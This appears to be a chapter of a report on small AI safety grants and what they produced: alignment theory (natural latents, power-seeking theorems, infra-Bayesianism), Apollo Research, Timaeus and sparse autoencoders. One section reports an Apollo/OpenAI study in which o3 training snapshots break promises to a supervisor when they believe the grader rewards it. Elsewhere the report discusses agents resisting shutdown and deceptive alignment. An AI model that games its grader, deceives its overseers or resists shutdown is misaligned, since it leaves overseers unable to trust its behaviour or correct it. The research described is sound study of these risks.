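Working as a group didn't protect AI Safety Camp's organizers from insecure funding either. In the camp's *Funding case*, they say they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff and lost their operations coordinator. They later warned that they would have to move on if they couldn't raise more money. SFF recommended $200,000 for the camp in 2025, including a $110,000 matching pledge.

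### PIBBSS and AFFINE

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits from the fields that Refine failed to reach. Its fellowship pairs alignment mentors with researchers who study intelligent behavior in nature and society. The idea is that an expert on evolution or the brain may already have concepts that alignment theorists need, and can contribute without first becoming a machine learning engineer.

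After its first fellowship in 2022, PIBBSS reported that strong candidates from other disciplines were easier to attract than expected, except in the more conceptual social sciences, and that it needed to get better at teaching the machine learning side of safety. Skeptics had doubted before the program that people with established careers elsewhere would commit to alignment, and PIBBSS described its early evidence on this as positive but preliminary. These are the organizers' judgments, and they don't show whether the fellows produced better theory than people working alone would have.

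Funders were confident enough in PIBBSS to keep funding it. The LTFF gave it $103,822 in March 2024 for a fellowship, a reading group and a program for longer-term affiliates. In 2025, SFF recommended about ten times as much, mostly as a matching pledge.

In 2026, AFFINE brought 30 people together for a month to think about the hardest parts of alignment, without expecting them to produce anything. Its organizers argued that most programs and grants demand results within months, which pushes newcomers to accept someone else's description of the problem and work on a small piece of it. The same argument applies to a four-month stipend, even when the researcher is free to choose the topic.

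The seminar had mentors, including Kosoy, but relied mostly on participants teaching each other. An app let people list topics they could explain and book sessions with each other. At first, participants didn't believe that nobody would judge them on output, and they tried to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. Telling them plainly that the goal was ambitious theory worked better than trying to design the right incentives.

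A month later, participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it, and on average they were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. For people who would otherwise work alone, those contacts may matter more than the lectures. The ratings came too soon to show whether the seminar led to better research, and the organizers put little weight on them. They planned to schedule less at the next seminar and leave more time for whiteboard conversations.

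### Who could have joined a group?

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Apollo Research founder Marius Hobbhahn argued against relying on solo grants. He called independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of people. Hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, he wrote, and women were more reluctant than men, though he had only anecdotes for this. He also thought many people work better in a team. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year, and let those that worked well together become organizations.

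Hobbhahn admitted that he was biased because he had just started an organization himself. But his argument also shows why solo grants were useful. He estimated that 2 to 20 times as many people could contribute as existing organizations had room for. According to the commenter who compared the field to academia, MATS accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and later only 4% to 7%. For someone whom every group had rejected, the alternative to a solo grant was doing no alignment work.

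Theorists had even fewer groups to join. Refine ran once, for five people, and AFFINE's first seminar wasn't until 2026. PIBBSS mainly looked for people with training in other disciplines. AI Safety Camp took theory projects, but they were part-time and lasted only a few months. In 2020 or 2021, a person with an unusual idea about agency could apply to MIRI, start a doctorate, or ask the LTFF for money. The LTFF was the easiest of the three to approach without credentials.

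We don't know how many people the grants served badly, because only a few have described their experiences in detail and nobody seems to have compared solo grantees with similar people who joined a group. Still, those few describe similar problems. Bussmann and the programmer both valued the freedom, or would have, but Bussmann needed coworkers and a steadier income, and the programmer needed a mentor. A fund can provide much of this without hiring anyone, by paying for a desk, giving longer grants, or arranging regular conversations with a more experienced researcher.

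The theorists who kept getting funded were often not very isolated. Wentworth, Lorell and the Eisenstat program all had sponsors within the field, and Shimi had a mentor during his LTFF grant. Wentworth did well, but he had his own agenda and a large readership, which few newcomers have.

Short solo grants were most useful as a trial. For about $9,000, Bussmann learned that he wanted to continue, and the fund learned something about him. These grants were a poor way to support several years of theory, because the researcher had to keep proving that unfinished work was worth another few months. They also suited people who couldn't move to the cities where most of the groups were. The programmer in Japan wanted to stay there for family reasons and knew of no alignment organization that would hire remotely. They wished for a mentor with time for a weekly video call.

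## What theory did the grants help produce?

The LTFF and SFF helped pay for mathematics about when two minds must share a concept, why an agent would keep its options open, and how an agent can learn about a world too complicated for it to describe. All three have led to theorems, but these are about idealized agents, and there is no public sign that an AI developer has used any of them to build or train a system.

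### Natural latents

If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is true and trained AI systems learn concepts similar to ours, people could state what they want in terms those systems already represent. Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of a natural concept. Wentworth and Lorell propose one in *Natural Latents* (2025), and they thank both the LTFF and SFF for funding the work. The LTFF was paying Wentworth to study abstractions by 2021, and SFF recommended money for both researchers in 2025.

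A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero or close to it, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

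The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is an example. You can measure it from any small region of the gas. Once you know the temperature, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about those in a distant region.

For example, suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Alice draws a coin and flips it in two batches of 10 (X₁ and X₂). Let Λ be the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because once you know the kind, earlier flips don't help you predict later ones. Redundancy nearly holds, because 10 flips almost always reveal the kind. The main exception is a batch with five heads and five tails, which happens about once in 670 batches. On average, one batch leaves about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin. If each batch were a single flip, it would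 leave 0.47 bits, and the kind of coin would be a poor natural latent.

Now suppose Bob makes the same predictions as Alice but explains them by how the metal is distributed, having never thought about kinds of coin. He may use any latent that, like Alice's, satisfies mediation. According to the main theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so any information they share must pass through it. Alice can read her latent off either part, so it is shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it. Nothing weaker than a natural latent would do, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's latent would have to be a function of whichever one he chose, so each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

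The theorem also works when the conditions hold only approximately. If Bob's latent falls short of the mediation condition by ε bits and Alice's falls short of the redundancy condition by δ bits, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In the coin example, this bound is about 0.005 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. Their character Carol notes which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her answer, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the coin's bias therefore determines her answer to within about 0.12 bits. But her answer isn't a natural latent. If you know only that heads came up more often, you can't tell whether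 the bias is 0.6 or 0.9, so the two batches are still correlated given her answer.

The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and if a natural latent exists, which is not the case for many systems. It guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it. Finding it could be very hard if Bob is a neural network with billions of parameters. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

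Much of Wentworth and Lorell's work in 2025 and 2026 was about a looser version of redundancy. Suppose cold weather fogs your mirror and gives you goose bumps. Once you've looked at either the mirror or your skin, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the other, but you can't work out the exact temperature from either. They call a latent like the temperature here stochastic, and they call a latent deterministic if each part nearly fixes its value, as in the definition above. They conjectured that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. In this example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the air is cold enough to fog the mirror.

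In April 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. After working on the problem for most of four months, they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and said they expected it to be the foundation for almost all their later work on the subject. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on this result because it uses the deterministic definition from the start.

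In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI language models, Lorell published a new proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that the errors of the best deterministic latent add up to at most C times those of any stochastic one, with C = 1,771. A constant that large is nearly useless in practice. If the stochastic errors were 0.001 bits, the proof would guarantee only that the deterministic errors stay below 1.8 bits, which is more than a yes-or-no variable can contain. Lorell and volunteers soon reduced C to 96, which lowers that limit to below 0.1 bits. Another computer-checked proof shows that C must be at least 1.948, and numerical tests suggest that it is about 2.

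Wentworth and Lorell had also conjectured that there is always an approximately deterministic latent containing everything the parts redundantly share. Grisha Pochuev disproved this in 2026, also with help from language models, and Wentworth judged the counterexample worth $300 of the $500 prize.

Other theorists, including the volunteers, have taken an interest in natural latents. Sam Eisenstat, whose research program SFF funds, has a related theory called condensation, which is also about when different agents will use the same concepts. The evidence that neural networks often develop similar concepts comes from other people's experiments, which Wentworth and Lorell cite, and not from the theorem.

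### The power-seeking theorems

An AI system with almost any goal might resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. People had made this argument informally for years, and Alex Turner set out to prove a version of it. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant for this work in September 2020. A first draft of the theorems was already public in December 2019, so that grant helped him develop work he had already begun. He and four coauthors presented the main version in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

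They used a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible over time.

Suppose an agent can go left into a room that it can never leave, or right into a hall where it must choose one of three other rooms and stay there. Each room gives a fixed reward at every step, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. The highest reward is in the left-hand room in 6 of them. In the other 18, an optimal agent goes right.

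You can also average over goals. If each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, going left is worth 1/2 on average, and going right is worth 3/4, the expected value of the best of three. Turner bases his definition of power on this kind of average. A state gives an agent more power if the agent could do better from there across many possible goals.

The general theorem compares actions in the same way. If the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the action with more outcomes is optimal for at least half of the ways to rearrange any given rewards. For example, if the left-hand room stands for shutdown and there are 99 rooms on the right, shutdown is optimal for only 1% of the arrangements.

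These percentages are shares of possible goals and don't describe how a real system gets its goal. A designer who puts the highest reward in the left-hand room gets an agent that goes left, however many rooms are on the right. Developers choose rewards deliberately, so a random arrangement is a poor model of what they do. But they can't specify everything they care about, and the theorem gives some reason to worry about whatever they leave to chance.

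The theorem also requires goals that are about states of the world, such as which room the agent ends up in. If each sequence of button presses instead has its own reward, regardless of the room it leads to, and the agent has the same number of buttons at every step, then as many sequences start with "left" as with "right," and going right no longer has an advantage.

Turner has since stressed another limit, that a trained network is not an optimal policy. Training repeatedly adjusts a network toward behavior that earned reward, rather than searching every possible policy for the best one. The resulting network may be far from optimal and may not pursue reward at all. In 2022 Turner and his doctoral adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, extended the argument to non-optimal decision procedures that people can redirect by changing some parameter. That covers far more systems, but the result is still a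 count, now of parameter settings, and someone would still have to show that training tends to produce typical settings.

The theorems have mostly influenced arguments about AI risk. People who expect advanced AI to seek power can cite a precise result, and skeptics can point to the exact assumptions they reject. In 2020 Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Turner's applications, reported several conversations with people who said Turner's research had influenced their thinking about alignment. Turner had also worked with DeepMind's safety team on his earlier subject, impact measures. This research collaboration is the closest link between the three lines of theory and a major AI developer, but it doesn't show that DeepMind changed how it trained its models.

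### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

The goal of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a mathematical theory of learning agents that can support proofs about alignment. A central obstacle is that standard learning theory assumes the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers.

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates them as evidence comes in. Suppose it can either play a machine that sometimes pays $1 or decline and get 50 cents. It sees the machine's result either way. It considers two hypotheses, that the machine pays 70% of the time and that it pays 10%, and starts out thinking they are equally likely. In fact the machine pays 40% of the time.

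Each win multiplies the odds in favor of the 70% hypothesis by 7, and each loss divides them by 3. Ten typical rounds have four wins and six losses, so the odds grow by a factor of 7⁴/3⁶, or about 3.3. After 100 typical rounds, the agent favors the 70% hypothesis by about 150,000 to 1. It plays every time because it expects 70 cents per round, but it gets an average of 40 and could have had 50 by declining. More evidence makes it more confident, so its losses grow forever.

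Adding a 40% hypothesis would fix this example, but it isn't a general solution. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is far more complex than any agent inside it. A set of hypotheses that included an exact description of the world would be too large to use. The world also contains people and other AI systems that may predict the agent's behavior and react to it.

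Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, so that it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent scores each action by its lowest expected reward across the set, E(f) = min E_μ(f), where f is the reward and μ ranges over the set. It then picks the action with the highest score.

For example, the agent might consider the hypothesis that the machine's chance of paying is always at least 30% but may change from round to round. That hypothesis is true of the 40% machine. In the worst case, playing is worth 30 cents, so the agent declines and gets its 50 cents.

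The same pessimism would also make the agent decline to play a machine that pays 80% of the time. Learning can reduce this problem. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the machine always pays at least 60% of the time. Both hypotheses are true of the 80% machine, and an agent that learns well should earn at least about as much as the more favorable one guarantees. That is 60 cents a round, so it can't decline every time. But if its only hypothesis were that anything could happen, it would never play, so the theory still depends on someone choosing useful hypotheses.

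Worst-case reasoning also causes trouble when new information arrives. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will draw a ball, and you win if it is yellow. If it isn't, you win only if you bet on the right color, red or black. Betting on black wins with any black or yellow ball, a 60/90 chance whatever the mix. With red, your chance could be as low as 30/90, so you plan to bet on black.

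Now you learn that the ball isn't yellow. If you discard the yellow balls and look at the worst case again, black looks terrible, because there may be no black balls. Red will win at least a third of the time, so you would switch to red and abandon a plan that was better from the start.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how infra-Bayesianism avoids this. The agent gives each distribution a number, called an offset, which records the value of outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. If there are y yellow balls, the offset is y/90, because you would have won with any of them. Betting on black is then worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90, which is still 60/90. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + y/90, which could be as low as 30/90, so you keep your plan. When each hypothesis contains just one distribution,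 the method is the same as ordinary Bayesian updating.

Recent theorems are mostly about how fast such an agent can learn, measured by regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known which hypothesis was true. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on regret for repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. It lists reinforcement learning, in which actions also change the agent's situation, as a possible extension.

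Appel and Kosoy provided that extension a year later. For an agent with S states and A actions that plays T episodes of H steps each, they prove that regret grows no faster than H√(S³AT), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The best earlier limit was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). If T rises from 10,000 to 1 million, the new limit on regret per episode falls by a factor of 10, and the old one falls by a factor of less than 5. They also improved one of Kosoy's 2024 results and worked out which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at this kind of rate.

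But the new limit gets worse faster as the number of states rises. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10-step episodes, it becomes the better of the two only after about a billion episodes, if the ignored constants are similar. The algorithm also needs too much computation to be practical, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one exists. Modern AI systems have vastly more than 100 possible states, so these results are far from being usable on them.

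Aryal and colleagues wrote what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation. Their agent handles only simple problems with a few outcomes, where its situation doesn't change from one decision to the next. When some of the uncertainty had no sensible probabilities, the agent did better in the worst case than ordinary learning agents.

They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. The agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million only if an accurate predictor expected the agent to take it alone. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box, which makes more money. This matters for AI because people and other systems may predict what a real agent will do and prepare for it. The implementation is small, but it shows that researchers other than Kosoy and Appel are using the theory. Two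 other AI safety programs, Kairos and SPAR, funded the work.

The grants are harder to connect to particular results here than with natural latents. The LTFF and MIRI shared the cost of a two-year stipend for Kosoy. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended funding for Kosoy's laboratory, CORAL, which is also Appel's affiliation on their joint paper. But the paper first appeared in April 2025, so money from that round probably came too late to pay for it. The grants clearly supported the people and the agenda, but may have paid for only some of the theorems.

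### The dispute over usefulness

Resolution is a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched in 2026 to work on theory and experiments together. Its founders wrote that no existing alignment theory nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models. This is one of the strongest statements of how little theory has reached real systems. The founders were arguing for a large new organization, so they had a reason to stress what small ones couldn't do, but as supporters of theory they also had good reason to mention any success they knew of.

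Others doubt the quality of particular work. One alignment researcher who studied Wentworth's research praised his intuitions and his willingness to look for a complete solution, but found the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming. When Wentworth and Lorell announced their 2025 proof, a reader congratulated them but said the previous results had been unimpressive because they seemed to strengthen the foundations without advancing the core ideas. The reader saw the new proof as the first real step forward in a while, but it turned out to be invalid.

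In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that MIRI's research would help with deep learning, and so far their doubts also look justified. Deep learning has advanced a great deal since then, but agent foundations still has no clear application to it.

The theorists' main reply is that they are working on a longer time scale. Jeremy Gillen, who found the flaw in the 2025 proof with Harwood, now leads or speaks for a group of theorists at Resolution that includes Eisenstat and the former MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they haven't seen yet, but AI researchers can't. Nobody can test in advance how a superintelligent system will behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. On this view, people need a new understanding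 of minds before they can build such a system safely, so it makes little sense to judge the theory by whether it improves today's models.

The long time scale explains why theory hasn't been useful yet, but it also means that theory may come too late. Gillen concedes that this work, like most AI safety work in his opinion, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. He generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race toward it, but still thinks it is worth building up the knowledge that alignment will need.

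Resolution's founders think theory could help sooner if theorists worked closely with people who run experiments. One of their goals is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method becomes acceptably safe as training time and data grow. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. The founders don't expect to change that, but they hope to prove guarantees under simplified assumptions, then change real training to match those assumptions as closely as possible. They also expect that some ideas from agent foundations could apply directly to language models.

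Theory could plausibly become useful this way, but this is still a plan. The skeptics are right about the results so far. Whether they will still be right later depends partly on how much time is left and whether anyone can turn definitions like the natural latent into methods that work on a real network.

### What changes when AI can prove theorems?

The 2026 proof about natural latents is a small example of how AI changes a theorist's work. Wentworth and Lorell failed to find a valid proof in 2025 despite months of effort. Using language models, Lorell found one in about a month, and volunteers using AI soon improved it. When one volunteer suggested a stronger version of the theorem, another volunteer's AI model produced a counterexample.

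The computer-checked proof settled the question but gave little insight into why the result is true. Lorell described it as unfit for human readers and made finding a simpler proof one of the next goals. Wentworth hadn't read it when he announced the result. One of the volunteers had used a lot of computing power but little personal time on the problem, and didn't think it was especially important to the wider research agenda.

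The AI may also prove something slightly different from what the researcher meant. In this case, another researcher had independently written a formal version of the conjecture without AI and confirmed that the proof covered it. Someone who works alone may not have a colleague who can do that.

In 2026 Wentworth, who had been skeptical of language models two years earlier, wrote that they had begun to greatly speed up his and Lorell's work by finding proofs and writing the code for his experiments on neural networks. He still found the models' interpretations of results and suggestions for next steps mostly useless.

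Resolution's founders drew a similar distinction in June 2026. They pointed to AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as a sign that automated research had become possible. But they wrote that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI didn't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. They want to hire people with that judgment and have AI do much of the proving and experimenting.

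They also argue that theory is especially suitable for automation. An AI system can produce far more research than people can read, so people need ways to reject what is wrong. Proofs and experiments can both do this, and using them together should catch more mistakes than using either alone. But they aren't confident that automation will work in time, because errors of judgment are much harder to catch than errors in a proof.

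Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. It confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. The grant is about 85 times what SFF recommended in 2025 for the eight recipients most clearly doing alignment theory, though it also covers experiments and computing. Resolution says it is spending so much now because AI systems can finally make real progress on theory, much more money is becoming available for AI safety, and AI developers are moving so fast that theorists working at an academic pace may not keep up.

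Gillen joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up agent foundations, but he doesn't know how much it will help. He also worried that research on automation could make AI systems more capable and leave less time to align them. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid work that does this.

Now that AI models make proofs easier to produce, funders probably gain more by paying people who ask good questions, and less by paying people mainly for their skill at proving things. Applicants are also harder to judge, because a difficult proof used to be good evidence of a theorist's ability and now may mostly show access to a good model. Grantmakers will have to rely even more on their opinion of an applicant's definitions and choice of problems, which were already the hardest part of theory for them to evaluate.

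Lorell and the volunteers proved and improved the natural latents theorem with widely available AI models, so this work may not require a large organization. Pochuev saw his counterexample as a sign that language models and proof checkers can help independent researchers contribute to mathematics.

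## Which organizations and experiments grew out of early grants?

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and works with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, is the clearest success to follow an early LTFF grant. Small funders also supported Timaeus, a group that uses pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn, and several of the researchers who developed sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a network. Larger funders paid for much of the later work, and some of the early grants were for quite different work.

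### From a stipend to Apollo Research

In February 2022 the LTFF awarded Marius Hobbhahn $30,103 for nine months of independent research alongside his doctorate in Tübingen, Germany. The managers who made the grant explain in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* that he had a good record of posts on the Alignment Forum and belonged to a highly selective German scholarship program. In May they gave him another $50,000 to test a way of finding promising people and getting them into AI safety faster. He also joined MATS, which the LTFF was also funding. Evan Hubinger supervised his research there on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so that its developers won't change it.

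The managers list several papers and the founding of Apollo as outcomes of the stipend. Hobbhahn mentions the grant in his CV but doesn't say there what it changed. He was already doing a doctorate, so the grant probably gave him more time for alignment rather than his only way into the field.

Apollo started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a funding request from that year, lists existing funding of about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $500,000 in SFF speculation grants and less than $200,000 from others. Hobbhahn's stipend was a little over 1% of that total. Hubinger and Tristan Hume of Anthropic, who each had a grantmaking budget on the platform Manifund, decided to add $300,000 between them. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support* records a further $2,178,700. Open Philanthropy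 therefore did far more than the LTFF to build the organization, though the LTFF had backed its founder earlier.

Apollo told the Manifund donors that it had enough money to keep its current team for about a year, but not enough to hire the additional people it could use. It later thanked them and linked to a review of its first year, but didn't say what it would have done without their donations.

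Hubinger worried that Apollo might grow too fast and that a small outside group might not get access to the most advanced models. The access problem, at least, turned out to be manageable. The Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 among the models whose published safety reports include Apollo's tests.

In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it had raised money from investors and was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. It now also sells software that monitors AI coding agents. Donors had paid for some of the research behind the company, and Apollo says it bought the intellectual property from its nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. It expects donors to keep funding part of its research.

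### A test for models that please their grader

AI developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training reinforces whatever scored well. The trained model may do what its developers want, or it may do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Nobody can tell which from the model's behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

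Apollo and OpenAI published a way to separate the two in July 2026, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose, in a programming task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

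They ran the test on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training. An earlier snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late snapshot's honesty depended much more on what it thought would score well.

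The invented documents were necessary because telling the model what the grader wants doesn't work well. The model may not believe it, or may realize that it is taking a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want. Giving the grader and the leaders opposite preferences also matters, because otherwise a model that follows the grader might assume that its developers want the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The researchers also repeated the o3 experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots chose the grader's preferred style more often, while their choices between users' and leaders' preferences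 changed comparatively little.

These snapshots came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. The late snapshot broke the promise nearly as often before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The large change came when it believed that honesty was rewarded. The result is still worrying for anyone who relies on alignment tests, because a model like this would do well whenever it guessed what the test rewarded.

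Two of the coauthors had small LTFF grants before they worked on this experiment. Felix Hofstätter got $25,383 in November 2022 to study how AI might manipulate people, and Jérémy Scheurer shared $4,300 with another researcher in 2023 to attend an interpretability program. The experiment needed access to OpenAI's unreleased snapshots, which grants of that size could not buy.

### Timaeus and the mathematics of learning

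In 2023, Timaeus's founders had no other funding yet and asked for money through Manifund for a six-month test of a new research agenda. In *When you donate can matter more than where*, a post arguing for fast early grants, co-founder Jesse Hoogland says the grant was their first research funding and let them start months earlier than they otherwise would have.

The agenda uses singular learning theory, which starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters produce the same behavior. Some solutions are in a sense simpler because their parameters can change a lot without making the fit worse. The learning coefficient, λ, measures this, with lower values for simpler solutions. The share of nearby parameter settings with error within ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

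An ideal Bayesian learner that has seen n examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the average error per example and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.02 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.01 and λ = 50. After 10,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 292 and the complex one about 560, so the learner prefers the simple one. After 100,000, the scores are about 2,115 and 1,576, so it prefers the complex one. The switch happens at around 43,000 examples. Timaeus wanted to know whether real networks go through similar sudden changes and build new internal structure when they do. If so, researchers could watch for the moments when a network learns something important.

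Real training doesn't work like an ideal Bayesian learner, so the theory might have told researchers little about actual networks. Timaeus named this as one of its main uncertainties in its first progress report. It was also unclear whether anyone could estimate λ for a large model. But in the podcast episode *38.2* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland describes using a version of λ to discover a new circuit, a group of parts that work together, in language models. A more recent Timaeus paper, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), connects estimates of λ to how far a network can be shrunk without performing much worse. This gives λ a practical meaning, though it doesn't make a model safer.

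The LTFF funded some of the people associated with Timaeus. It gave Liam Carroll $8,000 in February 2023 to explain singular learning theory to computer scientists, and Zachary Furman $40,000 that October to work with Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who first proposed the agenda. In 2025 SFF recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, including a $206,000 matching pledge.

Not everything worked out. In a later request on Manifund, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to apply its methods to four safety problems and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) explains what happened to each:

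- **Testing models by understanding them:** the work fed into a project that Timaeus never published, partly because other researchers had reached some of its main ideas independently. Some of the rest went into the compression paper, which the UK AI Security Institute funded.
- **Detecting hidden backdoors:** Timaeus didn't build a detector, but someone else succeeded with a closely related method.
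- **Whether training favors simple or deceptive solutions:** this led to a position paper and then to *Patterning*, a 2026 conference paper. Patterning turns interpretability around, choosing training data to produce a particular structure in a network instead of looking for structure afterward. Timaeus is applying it to biases in the models that score other models' answers.
- **Preventing attacks that use very long prompts:** Timaeus dropped this project, though it studied related questions elsewhere.

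Lack of money explains part of this, and Timaeus also says its priorities changed. In 2023 its founders expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years. They have produced new ways to study and influence training, but there is no sign yet that a leading developer uses them to align its models.

Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that hiring so many experienced researchers could leave fewer opportunities for newcomers. It has a small budget for grants to alignment researchers elsewhere, which could help some newcomers.

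### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely stands for a single concept, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers. It can do this by giving each concept its own combination of numbers. For example, two numbers are enough for three concepts if the first concept is (1, 0), the second is (−0.5, 0.87) and the third is (−0.5, −0.87). Activations of (−1, 1.74) then mean that the second concept is present at strength 2, which nobody could tell from either number alone.

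A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to find these combinations. It learns a large dictionary of them without being given the concepts in advance, and it rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few entries. Training minimizes |x − Σfᵢdᵢ|² + αΣfᵢ, where x is the activations, dᵢ is an entry, fᵢ ≥ 0 is its strength, and α sets the penalty for using more entries.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried this on two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The entries they found scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than those from other methods. They also traced one behavior to particular entries more precisely than earlier methods allowed. The behavior was working out who receives something in a sentence, such as completing "When Mary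 and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The paper's five authors worked outside the main AI companies, at places including MATS, Apollo and the open research group EleutherAI. Four of them had LTFF grants at some point, but the fund's part in the paper is less direct than that suggests. They posted it on September 15, 2023, and the LTFF's grants for autoencoder work date from October: $40,000 to Logan Smith, $35,923 to Hoagy Cunningham and $7,929 to Aidan Ewart. Cunningham's grant was partly for drafting a paper, so it may have covered some work already under way. Smith's was for extending the method.

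Before that, the LTFF had paid three of the authors a total of $144,668 for other projects. Lee Sharkey received $44,668 to work on ways to monitor artificial agents, as listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020). Cunningham received $20,000 to study how models might hide messages, and Smith received $80,000 to work on language model tools and a theory of how AI systems acquire values. These grants helped the authors stay in the field until they found a better project. Zhang and colleagues discuss the autoencoder work under the title of Smith's earlier grant for language model tools, so a reader could credit the wrong grant.

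People also disagree about how much the independent work mattered. Anthropic published similar research around the same time. Linch Zhang thought the two efforts together were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, and believed Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers. A senior figure in technical AI safety strongly objected to an early draft of Zhang's account and thought only Anthropic's results were convincing enough for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible but didn't feel qualified to settle it. Hume, however, wrote in 2023 that earlier work by Hobbhahn and Sharkey had contributed significantly to Anthropic's research on the method.

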